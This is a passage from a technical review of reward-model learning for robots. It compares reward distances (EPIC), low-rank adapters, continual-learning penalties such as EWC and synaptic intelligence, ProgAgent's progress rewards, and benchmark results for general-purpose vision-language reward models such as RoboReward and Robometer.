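Returns and success rates measure behaviour, so to compare the rewards themselves, Marta and colleagues used a distance that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They give an example of what a behavioural test can miss. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot correctly goes to A, but if someone later blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

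Subtracting one reward from another doesn't work, because rewards that look different can be equivalent. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping, the addition of terms that cancel along a trajectory. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance ignores both. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

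Here s′ is the state that follows action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the first term rises by γ and the second falls by γ, so the standard form stays the same. The other two terms remove the effects of the starting state and of any constant.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

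EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. For the drawer example, the paper gives the distance of each adapted reward from the original. The table adds the correlation that each distance implies and repeats the style returns with 200 comparisons.

| | FLoRA | SURF | Co-training | Full fine-tuning |
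|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance from the original reward | 0.216 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.327 |
| Implied correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Style return | −94 | −126 | −29 | −18 |

FLoRA's reward stayed closest to the original. But even a perfect adaptation would move the reward, because the new reward should include the new preference, and a model that ignored the 200 comparisons would score best on this measure. The two methods whose rewards moved least also learned the style worst. A fairer measure would be the distance to the researchers' target, the sum of the original and style rewards. The paper does not report that distance, error bars, the coverage distribution, or the distance before adaptation.

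The same distance can also be harmless or serious, depending on which rewards change. If four behaviours have standardised rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.8 and a distance of 0.316, about the same as for co-training and full fine-tuning. A robot using this reward would no longer pick the best behaviour. Swapping the bottom two instead gives the same distance but would not change the robot's choice.

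Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the return lost by following one reward's best policy instead of the other's. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the coverage distribution gives little weight to places that the policies visit. At the distances in the table, this bound is too loose to guarantee anything. With a reward of size 1 at every step and γ at 0.99, the bound for FLoRA is at least 346, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200. There is no matching lower bound, so a large distance need not cause any loss.

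*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes the first step because it evaluates a learned reward on situations unlike anything in its training data, where the output may be meaningless. The criticism concerns impossible transitions, such as an arm jumping across the room in one step. The reward model in FLoRA takes only the state and action as input, so impossible next states matter less, but unlikely combinations of state and action could still distort the figures.

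### What the old data could not do

Co-training was the only method with the original comparisons, which should have helped it stay close to the original reward. Yet it came third on this measure, and Marta and colleagues don't explain why. Part of the reason must be that it learned the new preference better than FLoRA or SURF and so had to move further. But its original return was also the lowest of the four methods with 200 comparisons, and with 400 it was well below FLoRA's, so it seems to have lost some of the original preference as well.

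One possible cause is a conflict between the two sets of labels. Suppose the original reward is 10 for a quick close from the left and 9 for a slower close from the right, so the old comparison favours the left. A style penalty of 3 for being on the left reduces that run's reward to 7, so a new comparison of the same two runs favours the right. The input does not distinguish the two cases, as with the missing task label in the hot-drink example. If the model sees both comparisons equally often, the best it can do is give the two runs the same reward, and the old preference is lost. In the drawer task such conflicts would have been rare if the program added the rewards in their raw units, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

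The mix of old and new comparisons used in training may also have mattered. The drawer task had 5,000 old comparisons and 200 new ones. If training examples were drawn at random from the combined set, 96% of them would be old. If they were drawn equally from the two sets, the model would see each new comparison 25 times as often as each old one, including the about 20 new comparisons with wrong labels. The paper doesn't state which sampling method was used.

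Old comparisons constrain the reward only for the behaviour they contain, which creates a third difference between the methods. Co-training lets every weight change, so the reward for other behaviour can drift without contradicting any label. FLoRA starts from the original reward for all behaviour, and its low-rank update limits how that reward can change. EPIC averages over a broad set of transitions, so it would include such drift.

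Replaying old comparisons helped preserve the original reward, though less than freezing the old weights did. Co-training beat full fine-tuning on the original return in eleven of the twelve settings. The four distances don't show that replay is a poor way to preserve a reward, because they are single figures from one task and the gap between co-training (0.311) and full fine-tuning (0.327) is small enough to be noise.

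### A correction with a limit

FLoRA places its correction inside the network's layers. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add theirs to the final reward:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior can be a designer's rough guess, a formula written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. It stays fixed while a separate network learns a correction to it from comparisons. In a button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping the same reward fixed and learning a correction reached 100%.

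Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning partly to the change of training objective, from imitating demonstrations to predicting choices. This change cannot explain the losses in FLoRA's experiments, which used the same objective throughout. Fine-tuning a reward model can apparently fail for more than one reason, and keeping the base model fixed helps in both cases.

Their design also has a limit that FLoRA lacks. The correction always lies between −1 and 1, while the prior is scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. At any single step, the correction can change the difference between two options by at most 2. If the prior separates them by more than that, no number of comparisons can reverse their order. This would protect a strong old preference, such as keeping away from people, from a few careless labels, but it would also prevent a user from overturning a strong preference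 that was wrong.

The experiments covered eight tasks with ten seeds each, and the method learned faster than its baseline with every type of prior. But the prior and the comparisons concerned the same task, and the goal was to learn from fewer comparisons. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the robot could still satisfy an earlier user.

### More than one adapter

All of FLoRA's experiments stop after a single adaptation. A household robot would have to adapt several times in sequence, for example to the side its owner prefers, then to a slower speed, then to her guests' preferences. Marta and colleagues leave multiple corrections, usually called adapters, to future work. They also warn that low-rank updates may not be enough if the reward must change a lot, and that the best rank may vary between environments.

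The easiest extension is to keep a separate adapter for each preference and use one at a time. Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues did this for policies in *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a simulated arm to pick up and move an object, froze that policy, and trained an adapter for each of six other Meta-World tasks. Across 3,600 training runs, adapters were about as successful as full fine-tuning. A rank of 1 was enough for the four easier tasks, while the harder basketball and peg-unplugging tasks needed ranks between 2 and 8. At rank 8, fifty policies took up 9.5 MB instead of 135.5 MB.

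Since the adapters share only a frozen base, learning one can't damage another, so Lyngset and colleagues didn't need to test for forgetting. But they found that the base limits what an adapter can learn. When the original policy had never used the gripper, the adapters struggled with tasks that required it. An adapter for personal space might struggle in the same way if its base reward model had never represented distance to people.

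A robot with separate adapters must choose the right one. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes language-model agents that first attempt each task with the unmodified model. If an attempt fails, the agent looks for an adapter from a similar task and trains a new one if none is close enough. The agents kept their existing abilities unless they accepted very loose matches, with a similarity below 0.30. The approach relies on the agent noticing its mistakes and on those mistakes doing little harm. A robot that needs its adapter for keeping its distance might bump into someone before it loads that adapter.

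Choosing one adapter is also not enough when several preferences apply at once, as when the owner wants the drawer closed slowly and from the right. Adding two adapters can produce effects that neither has alone. For example, a ReLU hidden unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the frozen weights give it an input of −1 and each adapter adds 0.8, either adapter by itself leaves the output at zero. Together they raise the input to 0.6, which activates the unit and changes the reward in a way that was not tested in any comparison.

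*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) trains a language model's adapters together so that each learns to work alongside the others. It assigns one adapter to each objective, draws a random set of preference weights, mixes the adapters according to those weights and scores the result on every objective. This requires all the objectives to be available throughout training, but a robot that meets its users one after another doesn't have them all at once.

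Work on reward models has the same gap. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) trained five low-rank reward models for five text-based environments, with 35,000 comparisons each, and a sixth on all the data combined. It used low-rank updates partly to limit forgetting, but did not train any of the models in sequence. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies a low-rank update to many users' reward functions jointly, so that users with little data can benefit from what others have in common. This resembles the shared components of Mendez and colleagues and raises the same question of what happens to an early user's reward when later users change the shared part.

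*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* comes closest to a sequential test. It retested language models on their first preference after training them on a second. Accuracy on the first preference ended at 61.4% or 55.4%, depending on the order, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Partial losses like these may be more serious for robots. Marta and colleagues point out that a robot that stops respecting its original task can behave unsafely and end the run abruptly.

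## Learned progress rewards in a robot that learns tasks in sequence

FLoRA adapts an existing reward model to one new preference, but a robot that learns whole tasks in sequence needs a reward for each task. *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) describes an agent that learns its rewards from videos of experts, without data on the experts' actions. The agent combines these rewards with two standard methods for limiting forgetting, regularisation and replay. Both methods protect the policy but not the network that produces the reward.

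### From a video to a reward

The reward model receives three images (the start of the task, the current view and the goal) and predicts how far the task has progressed. For training, Tan and colleagues take frames i, j and g, in that order, from an expert video. The correct answer for frame j is:

progress = (j − i) / (g − i)

If the start is frame 0 and the goal is frame 200, frame 50 has a progress value of 0.25. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution, and training reduces the KL divergence between this distribution and one centred on the correct value. The method assumes that experts move steadily towards the goal.

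ProgAgent then treats the mean prediction as a potential, Φ, and pays the robot for increasing it:

reward = γΦ(current view) − Φ(previous view)

With γ at 0.99, moving from 0.50 to 0.55 earns 0.0445, and standing still at 0.50 costs 0.005.

This is potential-based shaping, so Tan and colleagues argue that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem they cite covers shaping terms added to a task's true reward, and in ProgAgent the shaping term is the whole reward. Over T steps, the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(last view) − Φ(first view), so in an endless task every policy would earn the same. In a finite episode, the robot earns more by ending at a view that the network scores as close to the goal. That is a sensible incentive, but it depends on the network's accuracy, not on the theorem.

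The progress ratio also discards speed. Suppose the resident from the hot-drink example films herself crossing the room slowly, and someone else films a quick crossing by the same route. The halfway point has a progress of 0.5 in both videos, so the reward model cannot learn that she wants hot drinks carried slowly. Her route can still affect the reward, because views far from it will be unfamiliar to the network.

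### Lower scores for unfamiliar behaviour

An untrained robot does things that no expert does, and a network trained only on experts may score some of them highly by accident. ProgAgent therefore also trains the reward model on the robot's own behaviour:

L(reward) = L(expert) + β × L(push-back)

The push-back term pulls predictions for the robot's views towards a wide Gaussian centred on zero, and β sets the term's strength. As the robot improves, its views look more like the expert's, so the expert videos and the push-back term pull the same prediction in opposite directions. If the expert videos pull it towards 0.6 and the push-back term pulls it equally hard towards 0, it settles at 0.3.

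*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a very similar reward, but ProgAgent does not cite it. PROGRESSOR's push-back lowers each prediction to 0.9 times its current value. On a simple reaching task, the robot succeeded early, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back kept penalising behaviour that was already close to the expert's. Their reward subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions, whereas ProgAgent's uses only the mean.

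Push-back resembles discriminator training and may cause the same kind of forgetting. ProgAgent applies it to the robot's latest behaviour, so the reward model could stop recognising clumsy early attempts, as GAIL's discriminator did in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Once a new task begins, the robot also stops producing examples of failure on the old one.

### Elastic weight consolidation

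A well-known form of regularisation is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network can usually solve task A with many different settings of its parameters, so there is probably a solution to task B close to the current one. EWC looks for it by adding a quadratic penalty to task B's loss:

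L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over parameters i of F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ* holds the parameter values at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value, and F_i determines the stiffness of that spring. F_i is the parameter's Fisher information:

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²]

F_i is large when a small change to parameter i strongly affects the probability that the model gives to an answer y for an input x. Near a minimum, F_i equals the second derivative of the loss, so it serves much the same purpose as the matrix H(t) in ELIRL. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, but EWC uses only the diagonal, which has one number per parameter.

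In the hot-drink example, the weights on speed and nearness were −1 and −2 after task A. The two passes compared in task A differed by 1 in speed but only 0.2 in nearness, so F is 25 times larger for speed (0.159) than for nearness (0.0063). The table shows the weights after training on the phone comparison, both with EWC at λ = 10 and with an equal penalty on the two weights. The equal penalty is set so that the phone choice reaches the same probability as with EWC.

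| Penalty | Weights (speed, nearness) | Probability of the task B choice | Probability of the task A choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stiffness | (0.71, −1.15) | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| EWC | (−0.71, 1.68) | 0.53 | 0.59 |

EWC ranks both pairs correctly, which equal stiffness cannot do at any strength. It does this by reversing the weight on nearness, because EWC protects weights only to the extent that the old data depended on them, and the old comparison hardly depended on this one. If the resident also cared about distance, but her comparisons rarely varied it, the robot would now come too close to her.

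Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of image tasks and found a similar advantage over penalizing changes to all parameters equally. They also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, but with EWC the agent learned to play several games. Besides the penalty, the agent relied on some game-specific parameters, a separate short-term replay buffer for each game, and repeated returns to each game.

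Storing a separate penalty for each task takes two extra numbers per parameter per task, which adds up over a long sequence. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes a version that keeps a single running penalty instead. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original paper derived the penalty for only two tasks, and that its suitability for more is disputed.

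### Synaptic intelligence and opposite requirements

Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017, uses the same kind of quadratic penalty but estimates importance while the network is training. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Hypernetworks*, describe it as a linear approximation of how much each parameter contributed to reducing the loss. At every step, SI multiplies the change in a parameter by the negative of its gradient, which approximates the resulting drop in loss. It adds up these products over the whole task and divides by the square of the parameter's total movement:

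importance = the sum of (−gradient × change) / (total change² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. With ξ at 0.05, a weight that moved from 0 to −1 and reduced the loss by 0.5 has an importance of 0.48. A weight that moved as far but reduced the loss by only 0.02 has an importance of 0.02. A weight that started at the right value and never moved has an importance of zero, even if changing it later would do serious damage.

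Neither method can help when two tasks need opposite values of the same parameter. Suppose task A needs −1 and task B needs +1. If the pull towards each value is equally strong, the parameter settles at 0 and the feature has no effect in either task. Making the pull towards task A's value four times stronger moves the parameter to −0.6, which weakens the old preference and still has the wrong sign for task B. The penalty also makes it harder to correct the model when the resident changes her mind.

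Huang and colleagues tested both penalties on a simulated arm that learned to open five doors in sequence. The doors included a pair with round handles and a pair with lever handles, and the handles in each pair turned in opposite directions. The penalties protected a dynamics model, which predicts the results of the arm's actions. After the last door, the arm retained on average 4% of its original reward on earlier doors with SI, 7% with EWC and 4% with ordinary fine-tuning. When the tasks were to push blocks with different mass distributions, SI retained 79% and EWC 4%. The averages come from four runs whose results vary widely, and the doors differed in more than their turning direction.

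Huang and colleagues' own method, HyperCRL, avoids such conflicts with a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. The hypernetwork turns a short learned code for each task into a separate dynamics model, so two tasks can have opposite weights. While it learns a new task, a penalty discourages changes in the weights it generates from the old codes. HyperCRL retained about 100% of the original reward on both the doors and the blocks. However, it assumes that the reward is known. Huang and colleagues note that the robot could also learn the reward within this framework, but they did not test this.

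### The network that ProgAgent leaves unprotected

ProgAgent trains its policy on a loss with three parts:

L(policy) = L(PPO) + λ₁ × L(replay) + λ₂ × L(SI)

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves the policy on the current reward. The SI term penalises changes to the policy's parameters, using a snapshot of those parameters and a set of importance values from each finished task.

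The replay term uses a coreset, a small sample of old experience. Each entry contains a state, an action and the action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. Training on these entries makes the actions that worked well more likely again. The coreset therefore preserves the scores of particular old actions but cannot score a new action in an old task, whereas CORE3's stored reward model can.

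None of these terms restricts the reward model. Tan and colleagues update it throughout every task, using expert videos and the robot's latest behaviour, and they don't keep an old copy or penalise changes to it. How well it retains earlier tasks therefore depends on which tasks the videos cover. If they cover all the tasks, every update rehearses expert progress on the old ones, though not the robot's old mistakes. If they cover only the current task, nothing protects the old rewards from being overwritten. The algorithm lists one set of expert data for the whole sequence, which suggests that the set covers all the tasks, but the paper doesn't specify this. In either case, the goal image reduces interference because it identifies the task.

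Tan and colleagues do not measure how the reward model's scores on an old task change after later training. The closest evidence is a chart of predicted progress on button-pressing, the first task, for an expert run, a successful run and a failed run. Progress rises in the first two and stays low in the failed one. But the paper describes these curves as the "expected outcome" and has no matching chart from before the later tasks. The researchers also did not train a new policy on the final reward, so how well that reward works after the sequence is unknown.

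### Three tasks from ContinualBench

The experiments use ContinualBench, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*. It places the objects for six tasks around one table, which avoids a conflict in an earlier benchmark. In that benchmark, the same part of the robot's input held the position of a door handle in one task and a drawer handle in another. Because the door handle swings and the drawer handle slides, no single model of the world could fit both without a task label.

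Liu and colleagues measure average performance, which is the mean success rate on all the tasks so far, and regret, which is the average shortfall from perfect success on the current task during training. Regret therefore measures how quickly an agent learns, not how much it forgets.

Tan and colleagues used three of the six tasks: pressing a button, opening a door, then closing a window. The table gives their main results as percentages, and lower regret is better.

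| Method | Button | Door | Window | Average performance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15.2 | 12.5 | 35.8 | 24.9 | 37.7 |
| SI | 22.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 40.0 | 33.6 |
| Rank2Reward, a reward learned from the order of video frames | 43.1 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 50.2 | 32.1 |
| GAIL | 48.9 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Coreset | 61.2 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 61.8 | 30.8 |
| Perfect memory | 75.3 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 31.0 |
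| Online Agent, Liu and colleagues' method | 98.5 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 72.9 | 27.6 |
| ProgAgent | 98.8 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 26.2 |

ProgAgent comes first in every column, but it beats the next best method's success rate by only 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 points, well within the reported error ranges. Its 98.8% on the button is good evidence that the policy retained the first task after learning two more. The window result can't show forgetting, because the robot learned that task last. The paper doesn't report success on the button and door just after the robot learned them, so readers cannot calculate backward transfer.

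In an ablation, removing push-back lowered average performance and success on the window task. Removing SI and the coreset together caused a severe drop in average performance, although the robot still learned to close the window reasonably well. Tan and colleagues trained the reward model the same way in that version, so a progress reward does not by itself stop a policy from forgetting. Because they removed the two defences together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

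### Whether ProgAgent beats perfect memory

The "perfect memory" agent keeps all its past data, repeatedly retrains a model of the world on it, and uses that model to plan its actions. The model may still be inaccurate, the planner may miss good actions, and the agent may have had too little experience, so another agent can do better even if it forgets more. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Online Agent had lower regret than the perfect memory agent. It uses a world model that is linear in fixed features and updates the model from running totals of all past data, much as ELIRL updates its shared components.

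Tan and colleagues attribute ProgAgent's advantage to its software, which can run thousands of simulations in parallel and so provide far more experience. They don't test this explanation by varying the number of simulations. Liu and colleagues limited their agents to 600 episodes of at most 500 steps, and Tan and colleagues don't say whether ProgAgent had the same limit.

The comparison is unfair in other ways too. Liu and colleagues gave their agents the true reward, while ProgAgent had expert videos that those agents lacked. Tan and colleagues' average performance and regret figures for fine-tuning, SI, coreset, perfect memory and the Online Agent also match Liu and colleagues' results to one decimal place, but those results came from a sequence of six tasks, whereas ProgAgent learned three. ProgAgent's own figures are also inconsistent. Its three final success rates average 81.6%, which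 should equal its average performance at the end of a three-task sequence, but the table gives 74.1%.

Even at face value, ProgAgent's lead over perfect memory is one point (74.1 ± 1.5 against 73.1 ± 2.5). A fair test would give two copies of ProgAgent the same videos, reward model and amount of experience, but let only one keep all its old data.

### Meta-World and a real robot arm

ProgAgent's abstract also claims success on Meta-World and in trials with a real robot. The experiments section reports results for neither, and the limitations discussion calls transferring the policies to physical robots an open challenge. *PROGRESSOR* reports both kinds of test for its similar reward.

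Ayalew and colleagues trained policies from camera images on six Meta-World tasks, with five random seeds. They trained their reward on 100 expert runs per task and compared it with those of GAIL, Rank2Reward and TCN, which learns from how far apart video frames are in time. On opening a drawer and hammering, their method needed only 10% of the training budget to earn higher returns than these baselines. It also did well on opening a door and inserting a peg, where almost all the others failed. Push-back helped most on the door and hammer tasks, but even without it the method beat every baseline on the reaching and drawer-opening tasks. The experiments tested learning on individual tasks and did not return to an earlier task after training on a later one.

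For the real arm, the researchers trained the reward model on about 1.29 million frames of people working in kitchens and then froze it. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks. Half of the demonstrations failed, for example because the gripper missed a drawer handle by a few centimetres. The robot learned by imitation, giving more weight to actions that the reward model scored highly. At the setting they used, an extra unit of reward increased the weight by only about 10%. The method still had the highest success rate on all four tasks, in 20 trials each, ahead of ordinary imitation and two other pretrained visual rewards.

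The reward was frozen during these trials, so it could not forget anything. It was trained only on videos of people, yet it scored successful drawer openings clearly higher than failed attempts once those began to go wrong.

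## One reward model trained on many robot tasks at once

ProgAgent keeps training its reward model as the robot moves from task to task. An alternative is to train one reward model on many tasks together, then freeze it before any robot uses it. Examples from all the tasks stay mixed throughout training, so the model doesn't learn one task last and overwrite what it learned from the others.

A reward model trained on many tasks needs an input that identifies the task it is scoring. Recent general-purpose reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pretrained on images and text, and take a written instruction along with images of the robot at work. The same model can then penalise speed when the instruction is "carry the hot tea" and reward it when the instruction is "bring the ringing phone". This works only if the instruction differs whenever the preference does.

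### Turning successes into failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained reward models of this kind to score a whole episode from 1 to 5:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

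Most of their videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. The demonstrations all succeed, so a model trained on them alone could learn to give every video a 5. The researchers therefore created failures by cutting some videos short and by changing the instructions for others. For instance, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as no success if the instruction is to clean the pot.

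OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions that would deserve scores from 1 to 4. A small language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejected inconsistent ones. A second source, RoboArena, supplied real successes and failures with progress scores from human evaluators.

The resulting dataset had 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, and no task description appeared in more than one of these sets. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on this data.

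Training on the artificial failures made the 4B model much more accurate. Its scores on the test set were off by 0.845 points on average, compared with 1.075 without the cut videos and 1.450 without both kinds of artificial failure. Even when the instruction is among its inputs, a model learns to depend on it only from examples in which the instruction changes the right answer.

### Twenty-two models compared

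The test set, RoboRewardBench, scores models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The overall error gives equal weight to each of 23 data sources. The table shows eight of the 22 models.

| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
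| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training on many robot tasks together clearly helped, since a fairly small model came first, ahead of Google's robotics model and much larger general ones. (The general models all date from 2025, so the ranking may look different today.)

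GPT-5 mini's second place may be inflated because the model was used to make the test. One person checked each test example while looking at GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score, and threw out examples with wrong scores instead of correcting them. This probably removed many of the cases that GPT-5 mini gets wrong. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it drops to fifth. RoboReward was trained partly on GPT-5 mini's labels and may have benefited from the same process, but it also comes first on RoboArena.

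### From accurate scores to working policies

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. In three simulated manipulation tasks, they ran reinforcement learning with reward models saved at different stages of training. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the final policy's success was 0.83. They measured accuracy on the same tasks the policies were learning, so the result does not show that high average accuracy across many tasks predicts success on a particular one.

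The RoboReward paper then improves a pretrained policy on a real WidowX arm, using two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

One frozen reward model therefore taught two different tasks, though not as well as a person did.

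RoboReward 4B did less well in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), where another group used it to train an arm to take a bowl from a cluttered dish rack. During training, the reward model signalled success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times, often because the arm had picked up another object. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, but it reached 85% with the group's own reward model, also called Robometer, which gave no false positives.

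Robometer learns from more than a million robot and human videos. It predicts progress through a task and picks which of two videos shows the task done better. Some training pairs show two different tasks but give the instruction for only one, and the model is trained to predict zero progress throughout the video that doesn't match. Robometer picked the matching video in 97.6% of such pairs when tested on scenes outside its training data, including some with new kinds of robot. When both videos showed the same task done with different degrees of success, it picked the better one in 82.5% of pairs. The 97.6% figure is good evidence that a single model can use instructions to tell many tasks apart.

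### Three reward signals from one base model

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained on 24 sources: 20 robot datasets from Open X-Embodiment, two collections of human videos and two simulators. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B separately for three signals, mostly with low-rank updates:

- Progress, a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- Completion, a yes-or-no judgement of whether the robot has finished.
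- Comparison, which of two moments is closer to the goal.

The training labels come only from time, much as in ProgAgent. Fine-tuning reduced the average progress error from 0.378 to 0.302 but barely changed the accuracy of the completion signal (from 69.2% to 69.4%).

The researchers then used the frozen models to improve a pretrained policy in ManiSkill3, a simulator absent from the training data. The success rate rose from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress signal, compared with 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. Adding the three signals together gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy. The differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

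Robometer reached 57.4% in the same test, and RoboReward 8B reached 53.4%, slightly below the starting policy. RoboReward was at a disadvantage because Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished episodes, while this test required a reward every ten steps.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose which of a policy's own attempts it should learn to imitate. They tested four tasks on two kinds of robot, with 60 trials per task:

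| Task | Starting policy | Attempts chosen by untuned Qwen3-VL | Attempts chosen by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The progress model helped on every task, which is the paper's best evidence that one reward model can serve several tasks and robots. Each task needs its own test, though, because the untuned model's choices raised the average success rate above the starting policy's but more than halved success on the drawer.

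### When the finished model has to learn something new

Joint training avoids learning tasks in sequence only for the tasks in the original collection. Someone will eventually want to adapt the model to a new robot, kitchen or user. Retraining on everything would avoid forgetting, but it requires all the old data and a lot of computing. Robometer's full training took about two days on four H200 graphics processors, which is manageable for a laboratory but not for a household robot. Fine-tuning on the new data alone takes much less computing, but it updates the model sequentially again, which can make it forget earlier preferences.

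Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer in this way on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 successful and failed robot episodes. Robometer's ability to rank these episodes, measured by a correlation from −1 to 1, rose from 0.436 to 0.802 with full fine-tuning and to 0.786 with low-rank updates. But they report scores for the fine-tuned models only on RoboFAC, so the effect on the tasks Robometer had already learned is unknown. The RoboReward and *Large Reward Models* papers also don't report retesting a finished general-purpose reward model on earlier tasks after fine-tuning it on a new one.

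The test would be easy to run, because Liang and colleagues already have evaluation sets for the original tasks and could score the model on them before and after fine-tuning. They could also compare the two kinds of fine-tuning, which did about equally well on the new data but might differ in how much they reduce accuracy on the original tasks. Their low-rank version also retrains the small output networks, so to restore the original reward, a robot would have to switch off the low-rank update and reload a saved copy of the old output networks.

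The closest evidence comes from RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL. They scored the model on every data source before and after fine-tuning. The 8B model improved on 19 of the 23 sources, stayed the same on one and got worse on three, so training on all the tasks together does not guarantee improvement on each one. On a set of household tasks called Austin VIOLA, the 4B model's error rose from 0.600 to 1.933, even though the training data included 167 examples from that source. That part of the test has only 60 episodes, but the 8B model also got worse on it, with its error rising from 0.700 to 1.200.

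The choice of new data also matters. The 4B version trained without artificial failures had a higher error (1.450) than the same model before any fine-tuning (1.032). Someone teaching a robot a new chore would naturally record successful demonstrations, and a reward model fine-tuned only on those might start giving high scores to failures.

Research on other models gives further reason to run the test. According to *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), training Qwen3-VL 4B to produce robot actions cut its score on a test of visual understanding from 88.87% to 0.04%, and mixing in an equal amount of general image data did not prevent the collapse. Predicting a reward is much closer to the model's original training than producing actions is, so the damage might be far smaller. But general-purpose reward models learn mainly by supervised fine-tuning, and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this method made language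 models lose much more of their earlier ability than reinforcement learning did. The usual remedy is to mix old data with the new, but *Actions as Language* (2025) points out that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and real-world trials.

### Finishing a task and doing it the way someone wants

A perfect score on these benchmarks would be little evidence that a reward model represents a person's preferences. Scores under RoboReward's rubric depend only on the final state, not on how long the robot took. If the robot rushes past the seated resident with her tea and puts it down in the right place, the correct score is 5. The resident would give a lower score, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

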